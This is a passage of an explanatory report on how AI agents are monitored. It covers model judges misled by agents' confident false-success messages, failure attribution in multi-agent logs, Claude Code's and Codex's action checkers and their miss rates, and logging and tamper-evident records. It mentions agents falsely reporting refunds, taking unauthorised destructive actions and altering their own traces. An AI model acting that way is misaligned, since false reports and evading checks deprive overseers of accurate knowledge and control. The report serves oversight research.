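Advani asked five model judges whether the agent had completed the task in a sample of the customer-service runs. Some prompts gave the judge a checklist, asked it to go through the run turn by turn, or left out everything the agent had said. The best score for separating false successes from real ones was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it could not see the agent's closing message. The other judges were GPT-4o, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, all much older than the leading models of late 2026, so a current model might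 do better on the same evidence.

The closing messages misled the judges. Runs that ended with confident phrases such as "successfully" received completion scores 0.27 to 0.36 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than runs that ended with an admission of failure. The judges therefore tended to treat honest failures as more suspicious than false successes, so someone relying on the judges would mostly learn about failures that agents had already admitted.

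Giving the judges the full task specification, including the actions a correct agent would take, did not help either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.63 with it. The judge still had to work out from the transcript whether the agent had done what the specification described.

Simple classifiers did better. They counted words and pairs of words in the transcripts and learned from labelled examples which patterns went with false success. One scored 0.83 on tasks that had not appeared in training. It took about a thousandth of a second per run, compared with about four seconds for a model judge.

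Part of this advantage comes from training, which the judges did not have. The selection of false successes may also have helped, because Advani relied on phrases in the closing message, which was also part of the classifier's input. But hiding the 30 most useful words barely changed the classifier's score, and a version without the closing message did almost as well. These checks make it unlikely that the selection explains the whole gap, although they used an easier test in which tasks could recur.

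A classifier trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, scored only about 0.67. A similar classifier given 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new setting scored between 0.79 and 0.83. To get those labels, a company would need to run state checks on some of its own agent's work.

The paper also states that the classifier finds four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge for the same amount of human review, but this comparison is unfair. Flagging the most suspicious 10% of runs caught 72% of false successes with the classifier and 13% with the judge. The published figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the runs in the classifier's test and about 45% in the judge's. At 45%, even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of runs could catch only about 22% of the false successes. The AUROC scores don't depend on these proportions,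 so they are better evidence that the classifier performed better.

The judges' score of 0.54 on the AppWorld tasks is also weak evidence against them. All of those runs had failed, and the test measured whether judges could tell runs in which the agent recorded a success from runs in which it recorded a failure. A judge that correctly called every run a failure could score about 0.5. The classifier's score of 0.95 shows that it can tell these two kinds of failure apart, but the test didn't measure whether it can tell failure from success.

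Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested monitors on 660 runs of an earlier customer-service benchmark. The agent was a small, older model that succeeded in only 64 of them. A Mistral judge scored 0.43, worse than chance, while treating runs with more steps as more suspicious scored 0.72. The best single monitor measured how far the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while it works) were from those in successful runs.

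| Monitor | Runs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Best model judge | Advani | 0.64 |
| Word-pattern classifier, new tasks | Advani | 0.83 |
| Word-pattern classifier, new industry | Advani | 0.67 |
| Model judge | Naagarajan and Streif | 0.43 |
| Length of transcript | Naagarajan and Streif | 0.64 |
| Number of steps | Naagarajan and Streif | 0.72 |
| Internal activations | Naagarajan and Streif | 0.79 |

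The activations are available only to those who run the model or have special access to it, which excludes most business customers. They were also less useful for the errors people are least likely to notice. In a set of failed runs with no tool errors, the score fell to 0.62. When the monitor wrongly flagged 10% of good runs, only a quarter of its alarms were correct if 5% of runs failed, and only 6% were correct if 1% failed. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using such a monitor to decide which runs people should review first, but not to replace human review.

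Judges seem to do much better when they can see what the agent changed. Yang and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the agent's database changes alongside those of a correct solution. The benchmark's judges, which voted three times on each question, agreed with human reviewers in 92% to 100% of audited cases. The model was newer than Advani's judges and had a correct solution to compare against, so seeing the changes may not explain all of the improvement. A live service has no such solution for a new request, but it can still check its own database.

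A verifier can also gather evidence itself. The system in *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) splits a finished run into claims, runs checks on them and saves the results for others to inspect. On 445 traces of command-line tasks, it was more accurate than the strongest ordinary model judge tested. In one case, the benchmark had accepted a program that broke a condition stated in the task, and the verifier produced a test that demonstrated the fault.

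These results suggest that a judge that reads only an agent's messages has the same problem as a person who reads only its report, because neither sees everything the agent produced. A judge of a chat answer can read the whole product, since the product is the answer itself.

### How researchers define the faulty step

Once someone knows that a run failed, the next task is failure attribution, which means finding the agent and the step that caused the failure. In a single chat exchange, only one reply could be at fault. An agent run may contain a hundred steps, and some systems divide the work among several agents, such as one that browses the web and another that does calculations.

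*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines the decisive error in a failed run as the earliest step whose correction would make the run succeed. Correcting a step means replacing its action with a correct one, keeping everything before it unchanged, and letting the later steps follow from the correction.

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a system has to count the films that appear on both of two top-ten lists. At step 12, one agent retrieves a correct table. At step 16, another agent compares the lists and leaves out *Demon Slayer*. At step 19, the system answers five instead of six. Correcting either step 16 or step 19 would make the final answer correct, but step 16 is the decisive error because it comes first.

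The definition ignores mistakes that don't affect the outcome, which are very common. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 500 debates between models that ended in the right answer and found at least one error in 91.2% of them. Reasoning errors were about equally common in successful and failed debates. The failed debates differed more in what happened after the errors, with models agreeing too early or ignoring corrections. A tool that flagged every mistake would therefore flag most successful runs too.

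Researchers disagree about which step contains the decisive error. Suppose one agent invents a fact at step 5, and a second agent, whose job is to check facts, approves it at step 7. Zhang's definition places the decisive error at step 5. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) would place it at step 7, because the checker could still have saved the run until then. A developer might reasonably want to fix both errors.

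### Three ways to search a log

To test whether models could find decisive errors, Zhang and colleagues built the Who&When dataset from 184 failed runs by 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the runs, roughly 27 minutes each, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first labels. They discussed the difficult cases until they agreed.

A model then searched each log in three ways:

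- **Whole log at once.** The model reads everything and names the agent and the step.
- **Step by step.** The model reads the log in order and decides at each step whether a mistake has occurred. It stops at the first step it considers wrong.
- **Repeated halving.** The model decides which half of the log contains the error, then divides that half in the same way until one step remains.

Repeated halving takes few choices, but all of them have to be right. A log with 16 steps needs four halvings, which leave 8, 4, 2 and then 1 step. If the model chooses the correct half 80% of the time, it reaches the right step with probability 0.8^4, or about 41%. To reach the right step 90% of the time, it would have to choose correctly about 97% of the time. A 128-step log needs seven halvings, and at 80% accuracy the chance falls to about 21%.

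Reading step by step has a different weakness, because one false alarm ends the search. Suppose the model wrongly flags 5% of good steps and catches the decisive error 80% of the time. If the error is at step 12, the model must first get through 11 good steps without a false alarm, so its chance of finding the error is 0.95^11 × 0.8, or about 46%. If the error is at step 60, the chance is about 4%. The accuracy figures in both examples are invented.

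The table shows the results for GPT-4o. Each accuracy figure is an average across two groups of logs, both tested with and without the correct answer to the task. The last column gives the average number of tokens the model processed per log in the group with longer logs.

| Method | Right agent | Right step | Tokens per log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% | None |
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% | 17,106 |
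| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% | 87,720 |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% | 34,659 |

Reading the whole log was the best method for finding the agent, probably because finding the agent requires comparing what all the agents did. It was worse than guessing for finding the step. The best method for finding the step was barely better than guessing, and the accuracy of all three methods fell close to zero on logs of about 100 steps or more. Two reasoning models of the time, OpenAI o1 and DeepSeek R1, did not solve the problem.

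The methods were more useful for finding patterns across many runs. In the system that produced the longer logs, all three correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures. A developer deciding which agent to improve could use that result, even though the methods were unreliable on individual runs.

### Results in 2026

Deng and colleagues tested the three methods again on the same dataset with the newer models GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max. The methods now identified the right step 14.7% to 37.5% of the time, compared with about 14% for random guessing on the combined logs. Repeated halving was the most accurate method with every model. Reading the whole log at once was still hardly better than guessing.

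Their own method first maps which steps used information from earlier ones, as in the path from step 12 to 16 to 19 in the film example. It then follows each suspected error forwards and backwards along these links. With GLM-5.2, it found the right agent in 72.3% of runs and the right step in 52.7%. For logs of 33 to 130 steps, however, it found the right step only 17.2% of the time.

Other methods that trace how errors spread have made similar progress. The table shows the share of steps they identified correctly. The shorter logs have at most ten steps, and the longer ones have up to 130.

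| Method | Shorter logs | Longer logs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, without a special method | 38.8% | 18.9% |
| *FALAT* | 46.0% | 29.1% |
| Liao and colleagues | 50.0% | 32.8% |

The first two rows come from *FALAT* (2026). *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) is the source of the last row. It used GPT-4o, the model from the original tests, and did not give it the correct answers. In the original tests, also without the answers, the best of the three simple methods found 16.6% of the steps in the shorter logs and 8.8% in the longer ones. The improvement in the last row therefore came from a better search procedure, not a better model.

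Scores are much higher on Who&When Pro, a newer collection of 12,326 failed runs. According to *ReCast* (2026), the collection's creators inserted one error into each of a set of successful runs and kept only the runs that then failed. On 300 of these, Deng's method found the right step up to 80.3% of the time, and even the three simple methods found it 64% to 72% of the time. The labels are more reliable because the creators know which step they changed. But one inserted error in an otherwise good run may be easier to spot than the several mistakes that often occur together in a real failure, so the lower scores on naturally occurring failures are probably a better guide to everyday use.

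Fuller traces also help error-finders. The Who&When logs show what each agent wrote but not everything it had been given to read. Chen and colleagues judged that at least 21% of the Who&When cases can't be reliably diagnosed from such logs, so they recorded 220 new failures with the agents' inputs, instructions and tool results. A model that could search the trace found the right agent in 54% of runs and the right step in 17% when it had only the agents' outputs. With the full trace, these figures rose to 66% and 30%. The agents' inputs accounted for more of this gain than the general information about the system.

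Inputs matter because an agent that repeats a false figure may have invented it or received it from another agent, and its output is the same either way. Letting the searcher rerun the system from a suspected step and test a correction raised step accuracy slightly further, to 33%. For these figures, the searcher knew the correct answer to the task. Without it, accuracy with rerunning fell to 28%.

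### Scores that a simple rule can match

Software can score well without analyzing the failure. Naagarajan and Streif tested a rule that always names the last step as the error, without reading the log. In three groups of customer-service failures, the rule was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time, and it beat every other method they tried on those groups.

The rule worked because of how the labels treat agents that give up. The researchers replayed 596 failures to look for an action after which the task could no longer be completed correctly. They found such an action in only 66 of them (11.1%). In the others, the agent had usually stopped while success was still possible, so the label marked the point where it gave up, normally near the end. When the researchers counted only the failures with a confirmed decisive step, the rule did little better than chance.

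The best results on Who&When are well above those of rules that always name the same step. Always naming the first step is right for about 16% of the shorter logs, and always naming the last is right for about 12% of the longer ones. Liao's method scored 50.0% on the shorter logs and 32.8% on the longer ones. GPT-4o's original results for reading the whole log at once were lower than those of both rules.

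A guess that is a few steps off can still save a reviewer time. In Deng's tests, the method that reads the whole log at once picked a step within three of the decisive error in 61% to 73% of cases, though it rarely picked the exact step. This helps less with shorter logs, where the seven-step window around the guess can cover most of the run. In a 100-step log, the same window would spare a reviewer most of the reading, but the methods do worst on long logs.

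All of these attribution tests also start with a run already known to have failed, but in practice a monitor has to detect the failure first. As a rough illustration, suppose a classifier flags 72% of false successes, as Advani's did, and a second tool finds the right step in half of those. Together they would trace 36% of false successes to their cause, and a person would still have to dismiss one false alarm for every correct alarm.

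## Software that checks each action before it runs

The error detectors in the benchmark tests check a run after it has ended, when its changes are already in place. Other software can stop a tool call before it runs. The simplest design requires the user to approve every action, but people soon stop reading the prompts. Claude Code also has a mode that skips nearly all prompts, which Anthropic recommends only for isolated environments. Fixed rules, isolated workspaces and action checkers are intermediate options that users can combine.

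### Fixed rules and isolated workspaces

When a tool call matches a pattern, a fixed rule can allow it, block it or require approval. For example, a developer can deny the command that publishes a software package. In Claude Code, deny rules apply in every mode, including the one that skips approval prompts. They don't interrupt anyone or depend on a model's judgement.

However, many of the rules people want can't be written as patterns. In *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, Yan (2026) compared the security rules in 481 public instruction files for Claude Code with the product's built-in controls. Only about 4–16% of the rules had a matching control, depending on how strictly a match was defined. For example, no built-in control could enforce "Never commit secrets or tokens", because the controls match commands and file paths but can't search the committed content for secrets. Such a rule is only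 a request to the model, and developers can't tell this from the file. The files came from capped search results, so the share may differ in other instruction files.

A sandbox limits which files and servers an agent can reach. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes one in which the operating system enforces these limits on the agent and any program it starts, so the protection works even if nobody recognises a command as dangerous. In the company's internal use, this sandbox reduced approval prompts by 84%, but someone has to configure access for each new kind of task.

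A sandbox does little to prevent errors inside its limits. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* acknowledges that Claude could still damage files in the folder it works in. One of the company's products can let Claude write to a folder but not delete anything in it, yet Claude could still replace a correct figure with a wrong one. An agent that issues refunds needs access to the payment service, and the same access lets it issue wrong refunds.

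An action checker considers what the user asked for as well as the command itself.

| Option | What it can stop | Interruptions | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask every time | Anything the person recognises as a problem | Frequent | Most rare dangers, once prompts become routine |
| Deny rules | Actions that match a pattern | None | Harm that depends on content or context |
| Isolated workspace | Access beyond set limits | 84% fewer prompts at Anthropic | Damage within the limits |
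| Action checker | Actions that look dangerous or exceed the request | About 200 times fewer stops at OpenAI | Dangers it misjudges, and most silent errors |
| Never ask | Almost nothing, unless the user adds rules | Almost none | Almost everything |

### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Each tool call goes through these steps, with a few exceptions, until one of them settles it:

1. Claude Code applies the user's own rules. Auto mode suspends very broad permissions, such as one that allows every Python program, because they would let the riskiest commands skip the checker.
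2. Claude Code allows read-only actions and edits to files in the working folder, except for sensitive files such as its own settings.
3. A second model checks almost everything else, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services.

According to Anthropic's March 2026 engineering account, edits in the project skip the checker because developers can review them later through version control, which stores earlier versions of the code.

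The checker sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's commentary or the results its tools return, so the agent can't talk the checker into a bad decision. This precaution makes sense because confident closing messages misled the model judges in Advani's tests. Anthropic also found that the checker caught fewer unauthorised actions when it could read the commentary and results.

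However, if the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that number, a checker that doesn't see the tool results can't tell whether the agent looked it up or invented it.

The default rules block actions that destroy data, send it to outsiders, weaken security or affect other people's work. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name. Auto mode would block this because the job might belong to someone else.

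The check has two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second reasons at more length about anything the first flags. Anthropic tested them on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and on 52 real cases in which Claude had tried something dangerous that went beyond the request.

| Stage | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
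| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removed most false alarms but let more dangerous actions through. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (pull request) doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history.

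### What happens after a block

When the checker blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without trying to bypass the block. A false alarm therefore usually leads to one retry and doesn't interrupt the user.

After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and approval prompts return. If the user approves the next action, auto mode resumes. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent would take about 5,000 harmless actions, on average, to reach twenty false blocks. But false blocks probably come in clusters, because a checker that lacks information about a company's systems may block the same routine action repeatedly.

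The user can also lift many blocks by giving permission in the conversation, but the message must name the specific action. According to Anthropic's current documentation, "you can force-push" is not enough because it doesn't identify which branch (line of work) the agent may overwrite. The user can also forbid an action, such as deploying before a review, but Claude Code may drop that message when it shortens a long conversation. The documentation therefore recommends a deny rule for anything that must never happen.

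Control doesn't always return to a person. In March, a run with no user present ended when it reached either limit. Now the software refuses the action and Claude keeps working, so a person may not learn about repeated blocks until later. Auto mode also encourages Claude to continue without asking clarifying questions, which saves time but gives users fewer occasions to look at the work.

### What changed between March and August

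According to Anthropic's August account, the checker now blocks sending code or secrets to outside destinations even if the user asks for it, so the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. The checker can also now tell whether a destination is public or private.

The checker now looks for unsaved work before any command that could discard it, because a command that is harmless in one project can destroy a day's work in another.

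Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the checker before and after some of these changes. The checker's miss rate on artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The August account doesn't include new figures for the 17% miss rate on real cases or the 0.4% false-alarm rate.

Customers' records show how often the checker blocks actions, but not how often those blocks are correct. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a block. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the checker is useful. But at the March error rates, about half of all blocks would be correct if one action in 200 were dangerous, and only about one in eleven would be correct if one action in 2,000 were dangerous.

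### Auto-review in OpenAI's Codex

Codex relies more heavily on its sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that Codex works freely inside the sandbox, and a separate agent reviews most requests to go beyond it, such as connecting to a blocked server or editing files elsewhere on the computer.

Unlike Anthropic's checker, the reviewer receives tool results and the agent's visible messages, though not its hidden reasoning. It can also look up missing information without changing anything. This should help with cases like "job abc123", but it exposes the reviewer to more of the agent's own account of events.

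After a refusal, Codex has to find a safer approach or ask the user. Auto-review stops the current turn after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. The user can approve a refused action for one retry, but the reviewer checks it again and may still refuse.

In the internal snapshot that Trębacz and colleagues describe, the reviewer refused seven of the 720 actions it considered, and Codex found another way to proceed in four of those cases. The reviewer also caught 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent went too far. Anthropic's checker caught 83% of real cases, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

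Neither company presents its checker as a guarantee. Trębacz and colleagues point out that the reviewer never sees harmful actions inside the sandbox.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared auto mode with manual approval in real use. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model then rated how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant harm at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database.

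Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Manual approval also did worse at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

These rates are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so the comparison between them depends on what the safety system flags. Suppose each mode had the same number of sessions, and ten in each contained serious harm. If the system flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 auto-mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the modes were equally safe. This could happen if, for example, blocked attempts often triggered a flag. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode.

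Users also chose their own mode, since auto mode was not yet the default, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at Gusto whom Vorwerck interviewed, leaves auto mode when he works on live systems and checks each tool call by hand. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more serious harm because more can go wrong in them. People may also give auto mode longer tasks, which could bias the comparison in the opposite direction because longer tasks have more opportunities for harm.

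The result agrees with the experiment in which the checker caught 89% of dangerous commands and testers caught 13.6%. It is reasonable to think auto mode is safer than routine clicking, but the real-use data can't show by how much. To measure that, Anthropic would have to randomly assign similar sessions to each mode and check every session for harm, including those the safety system hadn't flagged.

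### Dangerous actions and wrong actions

An action checker looks for actions that could cause serious damage or that the user didn't authorise. An action can pass both checks and still be wrong.

| Action | Dangerous? | Wrong? | What auto mode would probably do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes an old test database that the user named | Yes | No | Allow it |
| Deletes the live database when asked to tidy up | Yes | Yes | Block it |
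| Writes "less than or equal to" where the task needs "less than" | No | Yes | Allow it without a check |
| Refunds the right customer the wrong amount | Not obviously | Yes | Allow it |

The third action contains the defect that only 1 of 12 programmers fixed in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. Auto mode would not examine this action, because it is an ordinary edit inside the project. In the refund case, the checker would receive the amount but not the order record that shows it to be wrong, because the record is a tool result. A low rate of dangerous actions is therefore weak evidence of how often the work is correct.

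Companies use separate tools to look for errors in code. Anthropic's Code Review uses several agents to search finished changes for faulty logic and features that no longer work. It comments on the changes but doesn't approve or block them. OpenAI chose to let its code reviewer miss slightly more errors in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers tend to ignore a tool that raises too many.

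In *How the Claude Code team does code review*, Wang (2026) describes how the team combines several kinds of check. Tests, a general AI review and a security review can each block a change. Software then sets the number of human approvals required (zero, one or two) based on the level of risk. Changes to some parts of the code always need a person's approval.

From June to September 2026, the number of changes the team accepted more than doubled, while the share it later had to undo fell by more than 40%. This is encouraging, but the team can undo only the errors it notices. The number of errors may also not have fallen, since twice as many accepted changes with a 40% lower share undone would still mean 20% more changes undone.

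### Which actions a person should still review

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and the March results support this advice. A miss rate of 17% may be acceptable when someone can easily restore a file, but not when the action could delete a company's only copy of its customer data. The checker also most often went wrong by misjudging what the user had agreed to, which the user is well placed to correct.

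Having a person check actions as well helps only if that person pays attention. If the software misses 17% of dangerous actions and a person catches 60% of those, about 7% get past both. If the person catches only about 5%, as Anthropic's testers did, about 16% get past both.

Human review is therefore most useful for a few important actions, such as changing a live database, where detailed prompts like those Hossain and colleagues tested are worth the time they take. Users of auto mode can reserve their attention for such actions by setting rules that always require approval for particular commands.

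Some users also keep control of messages to other people, which may be impossible to take back. Evan Magnussen, an engineering manager at Garner Health, told Vorwerck that he had configured auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, uses auto mode for all his own coding, but when Claude reviews a colleague's code for him, he reads the review before it goes out.

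## What agent logs record, and what the rules require

If the action checker and the person both miss an error, a record of what the agent did can still reveal it later. In a chat, the transcript is usually enough, because it contains nearly everything the user saw. Jake Moffatt's screenshot was enough for Air Canada's representative to admit the chatbot's mistake. An agent's transcript contains its messages and perhaps its tool calls, but it may omit what changed in the files, records or accounts. Without those changes, a reader can check whether the agent's account is consistent, but not whether it is true.

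### The refund example as a log

The log below shows the earlier refund example, with invented details. The agent looks up an order, fails to refund it and tells the customer it was refunded.

| Field | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run | R-204 | R-204 | R-204 | R-204 |
| Parent step | None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tool | None (run starts) | Find order | Issue refund | None (message to customer) |
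| Inputs | Request to refund order 881 | Order 881 | Order 881, $240 | Results of steps 2 and 3 |
| Result | None | $240, paid by card | No refund | "Your $240 refund has been processed" |
| Error | None | None | Payment service rejected the request | None |
| Permission | Customer's request | Standing rule allows reading | Standing rule allows refunds up to $500 | None needed |
| Refunds on record before | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
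| Refunds on record after | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The result and error fields in step 3 contradict the message in step 4, and so does the number of refunds on record afterwards, which is still zero. The result and error are easier to record than the refund count because the software that runs the tool already has them.

However, the error field helps only if the tool marks its failure. If the tool returned "ok" with an unusable value, as in many of the tests by Sethi and colleagues, the field would be empty, and anyone searching the log for errors would miss the failure, as the agent did. The field would also be empty if the agent had never called the refund tool. Checking the number of refunds would reveal the false report in either case.

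If a colleague issued the same refund by hand during the run, the count would rise to one and the agent's claim would appear true. Recording each refund's identifier with the step that created it would prevent this. The count also doesn't show whether a refund was for the right amount, so someone has to compare the amount with the order.

The permission field shows that a standing rule allowed the refund and that no person looked at it, though it doesn't reveal the error. Without this field, an investigator couldn't tell whether someone had carelessly approved the refund or nobody had reviewed it.

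### OpenTelemetry's nested records

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for recording what software does. Its conventions for generative AI give standard names to the details of model calls and tool calls, so different products can read the same log. Each operation gets a record called a span, which has a start time, an end time and a link to the operation that started it. The spans from an agent run form a tree, with the run at the top and its model and tool calls underneath.

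OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* describes the record of a tool call, and OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* describes the record of an agent run. The table compares both documents, as they stood in April 2026, with the refund log.

| Field in the refund log | What the conventions provide |
|---|---|
| Run and step | Identifiers for the trace and each span, plus a conversation identifier if the software has one |
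| Parent step | Identifier of the parent span |
| Tool | Name, recommended |
| Inputs | Optional, off by default |
| Result | Optional, off by default, and only for successful calls |
| Error | Required if the call ended in an error |
| Permission | No field |
| State before and after | No field |

With the default settings, the log would record that the refund tool had ended in an error, but not the order number, the amount or the agent's message to the customer. An engineer would not know from the log that the agent had told the customer the refund had succeeded.

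The project leaves this content out because prompts and results can be large and expensive to store, they often contain personal data, and the engineers who need to see response times may have no right to read customers' messages. *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* (Holloran, 2026) adds that a company's logging supplier probably has looser access controls than the company's own database. For live systems, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately, under its own access controls, and putting only a reference to it in the span.

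The default settings hide both the agents' inputs and their outputs, so a company that keeps these settings loses much of the evidence it would need later. Chen and colleagues found that hiding the inputs alone made the failing step much harder to locate.

Companies can add their own fields for permission and state. The conventions also include an evaluation event, which Greptime (2026) dates to version 1.38. It can hold a score, a label and an explanation, so a merchant could use it to attach the result of a state check to the run. OpenTelemetry only provides a place for such a result, and other software has to do the checking (Boyu Wang, 2026, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*).

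The conventions are still unfinished. According to Wang, the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release from it by 21 August. On 4 December, Holloran said everything in the repository was still marked "Development", which means names can change. Version 1.37 had already replaced the field that identifies the model's supplier. An alert that still uses an old name may match nothing and report zero problems, failing silently like the 67 checks in Wu's system that ran no code.

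Adoption is growing despite this. *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic began a public beta that lets developers send traces from its platform to their existing logging tools. Wang's employer, TrueFoundry, sells a product that exports similar records. These examples show that suppliers support the format, but they don't show how many companies record enough to catch a false report.

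Logging mainly takes engineering time. Engineers have to find where to create the records in each agent framework, then test them and update them as the framework changes. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes an attempt to give much of this work to a team of agents, while engineers review the plan and the finished code. This could save engineers time, but a silent defect in the agents' code could remove the evidence of other defects.

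### Records made outside the agent

The software that runs an agent usually also writes the agent's trace, so a fault in that software can damage both the work and the record of it. An agent may also alter what goes into the trace, as some of OpenAI's agents did before the Hugging Face intrusion. Other parts of the system can keep records that don't depend on the agent.

The service that the agent called is often the best source. In the refund example, the payment service has a record of whether it created a refund, regardless of what the agent wrote. Services that handle payments, bookings or email generally keep such records anyway, so the main extra work is matching each record to the right run. The records show that someone with valid access requested a refund, but not whether the customer wanted one.

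An operating system can record the files that a program opens, the other programs it starts and the servers it contacts. This record includes actions missing from the agent's own log, such as those of a script that the agent wrote and ran. In Wu's 60-day backup failure, the operating system's audit log contained the evidence that every other tool had missed. But these records are numerous and lack context. An entry may show that a program wrote to a customer file, but not why it did so or whether the new figure was correct. The technique is mature in ordinary computing, and OpenTelemetry's software for recording at this level reached version 1.0 in 2026.

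A third option is to record the traffic between the agent and the model. Chen and colleagues collected their traces this way, using software that copied every request and response without changing the agents. Wang describes a commercial version, called a gateway, whose main limit is that it records only what passes through it. It misses tools that the agent runs on its own computer and calls that bypass the gateway.

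For refunds, a company could compare its agent's trace with the payment service's records. A refund reported only in the trace suggests a false success, while one found only in the payment records suggests that something acted outside the logged system, which reviewing traces alone could not reveal.

### Tamper-evident logs

A tamper-evident log makes later changes detectable. The usual method relies on a hash, a short code calculated from a piece of data, which changes if anyone alters the data. Each entry's hash also covers the hash of the entry before it:

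hash of entry n = H(entry n, hash of entry n − 1)

If someone edits step 3 of the refund log to remove the error, that step's hash no longer matches, and neither do the hashes of the later steps. The person could recalculate them all, so an outside party needs to hold a copy of the latest hash. If the recalculated hash differs from that copy, someone has changed the log.

This protects against a company that rewrites its records after a complaint, or an agent that gains access to old logs, but it doesn't make the original entries true. The log would preserve the false message "Your $240 refund has been processed", and the chain of hashes would still be valid if the agent's software never recorded the rejected call. The hashes also wouldn't have exposed the falsified entries in OpenAI's traces, because the agents wrote them during the runs.

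Calculating the hashes takes little computation, but deleting personal data is awkward because removing an entry breaks the chain. A company can avoid this by keeping the personal content elsewhere and putting only its hash in the log. Some cloud services, including Amazon's CloudTrail, already offer tamper-evident records of account activity. These records cover actions taken through the cloud service, including those taken by agents, so they can help even if the agent's own trace is not tamper-evident.

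### Agent identifiers and shared logs

When an agent affects another organisation, that organisation and the agent's operator each hold part of the evidence. After the Hugging Face intrusion, the victim's logs showed the attack, but OpenAI held the traces that explained it.

*Visibility into AI Agents*, a 2024 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, considers three ways to make agents easier to follow: identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. An identifier shows the other party that it is dealing with an agent, and may also show which agent and who is responsible for it. If the airline, the bank and the agent's developer all keep the identifier with their records, they can later put the events in order. The paper also considers how such records could threaten privacy and give power to whoever holds them.

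*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) describes identifiers as part of a wider set of shared systems. The set also includes ways to tie an agent's actions to a person or company, report incidents and undo harmful actions. The ability to undo actions is important because identifying the agent that sent a wrong payment doesn't return the money.

The agent identifier in OpenTelemetry's conventions helps developers tell agents apart in their own logs, but it doesn't prove an agent's identity to outsiders. Even the field for the model's supplier may be wrong, because several companies offer models through an interface that looks like OpenAI's.

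Shared identifiers would probably be most useful for accidental errors, such as booking the same room twice. An agent that breaks into a system has little reason to present a valid identifier. Services could refuse agents that have none, but they would first need a reliable way to tell agents from people, and smaller developers might struggle to meet the requirements. Businesses would also have to agree on who could see the shared records. Because of these difficulties, shared identifiers are the least developed of the four designs, although they are the only one intended for errors that involve more than one company.

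### Volume, private data and missing links

Complete logs can become very large because an agent sends its earlier messages and tool results back to the model at each step. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens and the log stores the model's full input every time. After 100 steps, the log contains 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100), or 5.05 million tokens, although the run added only 100,000. Storing each message once and referring to it later avoids most of the repetition, but a reader then needs software to reconstruct the model's input at a given step.

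Companies often save space by keeping only a sample of runs. Some software chooses which records to keep at the start of each operation, when it is clear that a refund tool is about to run but not whether the refund will fail. Suppose 20 of 10,000 runs contain a false report and the company keeps a random 1%. The chance that it keeps none of the 20 is 0.99^20, or about 82%. The company could instead choose after each run and keep every run that recorded an error, but runs with silent errors would still be kept only by chance. OpenTelemetry allows a company to save the content of model calls separately even when it discards the span that records the call, which preserves more evidence but saves less space.

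Privacy creates a similar trade-off. Wang describes a setting that removes the inputs and outputs from exported records but keeps the response times, token counts and model names, which are enough to investigate a slow agent. To investigate the refund, the company would also need the amount and the closing message, so it might keep those two fields and mask the rest.

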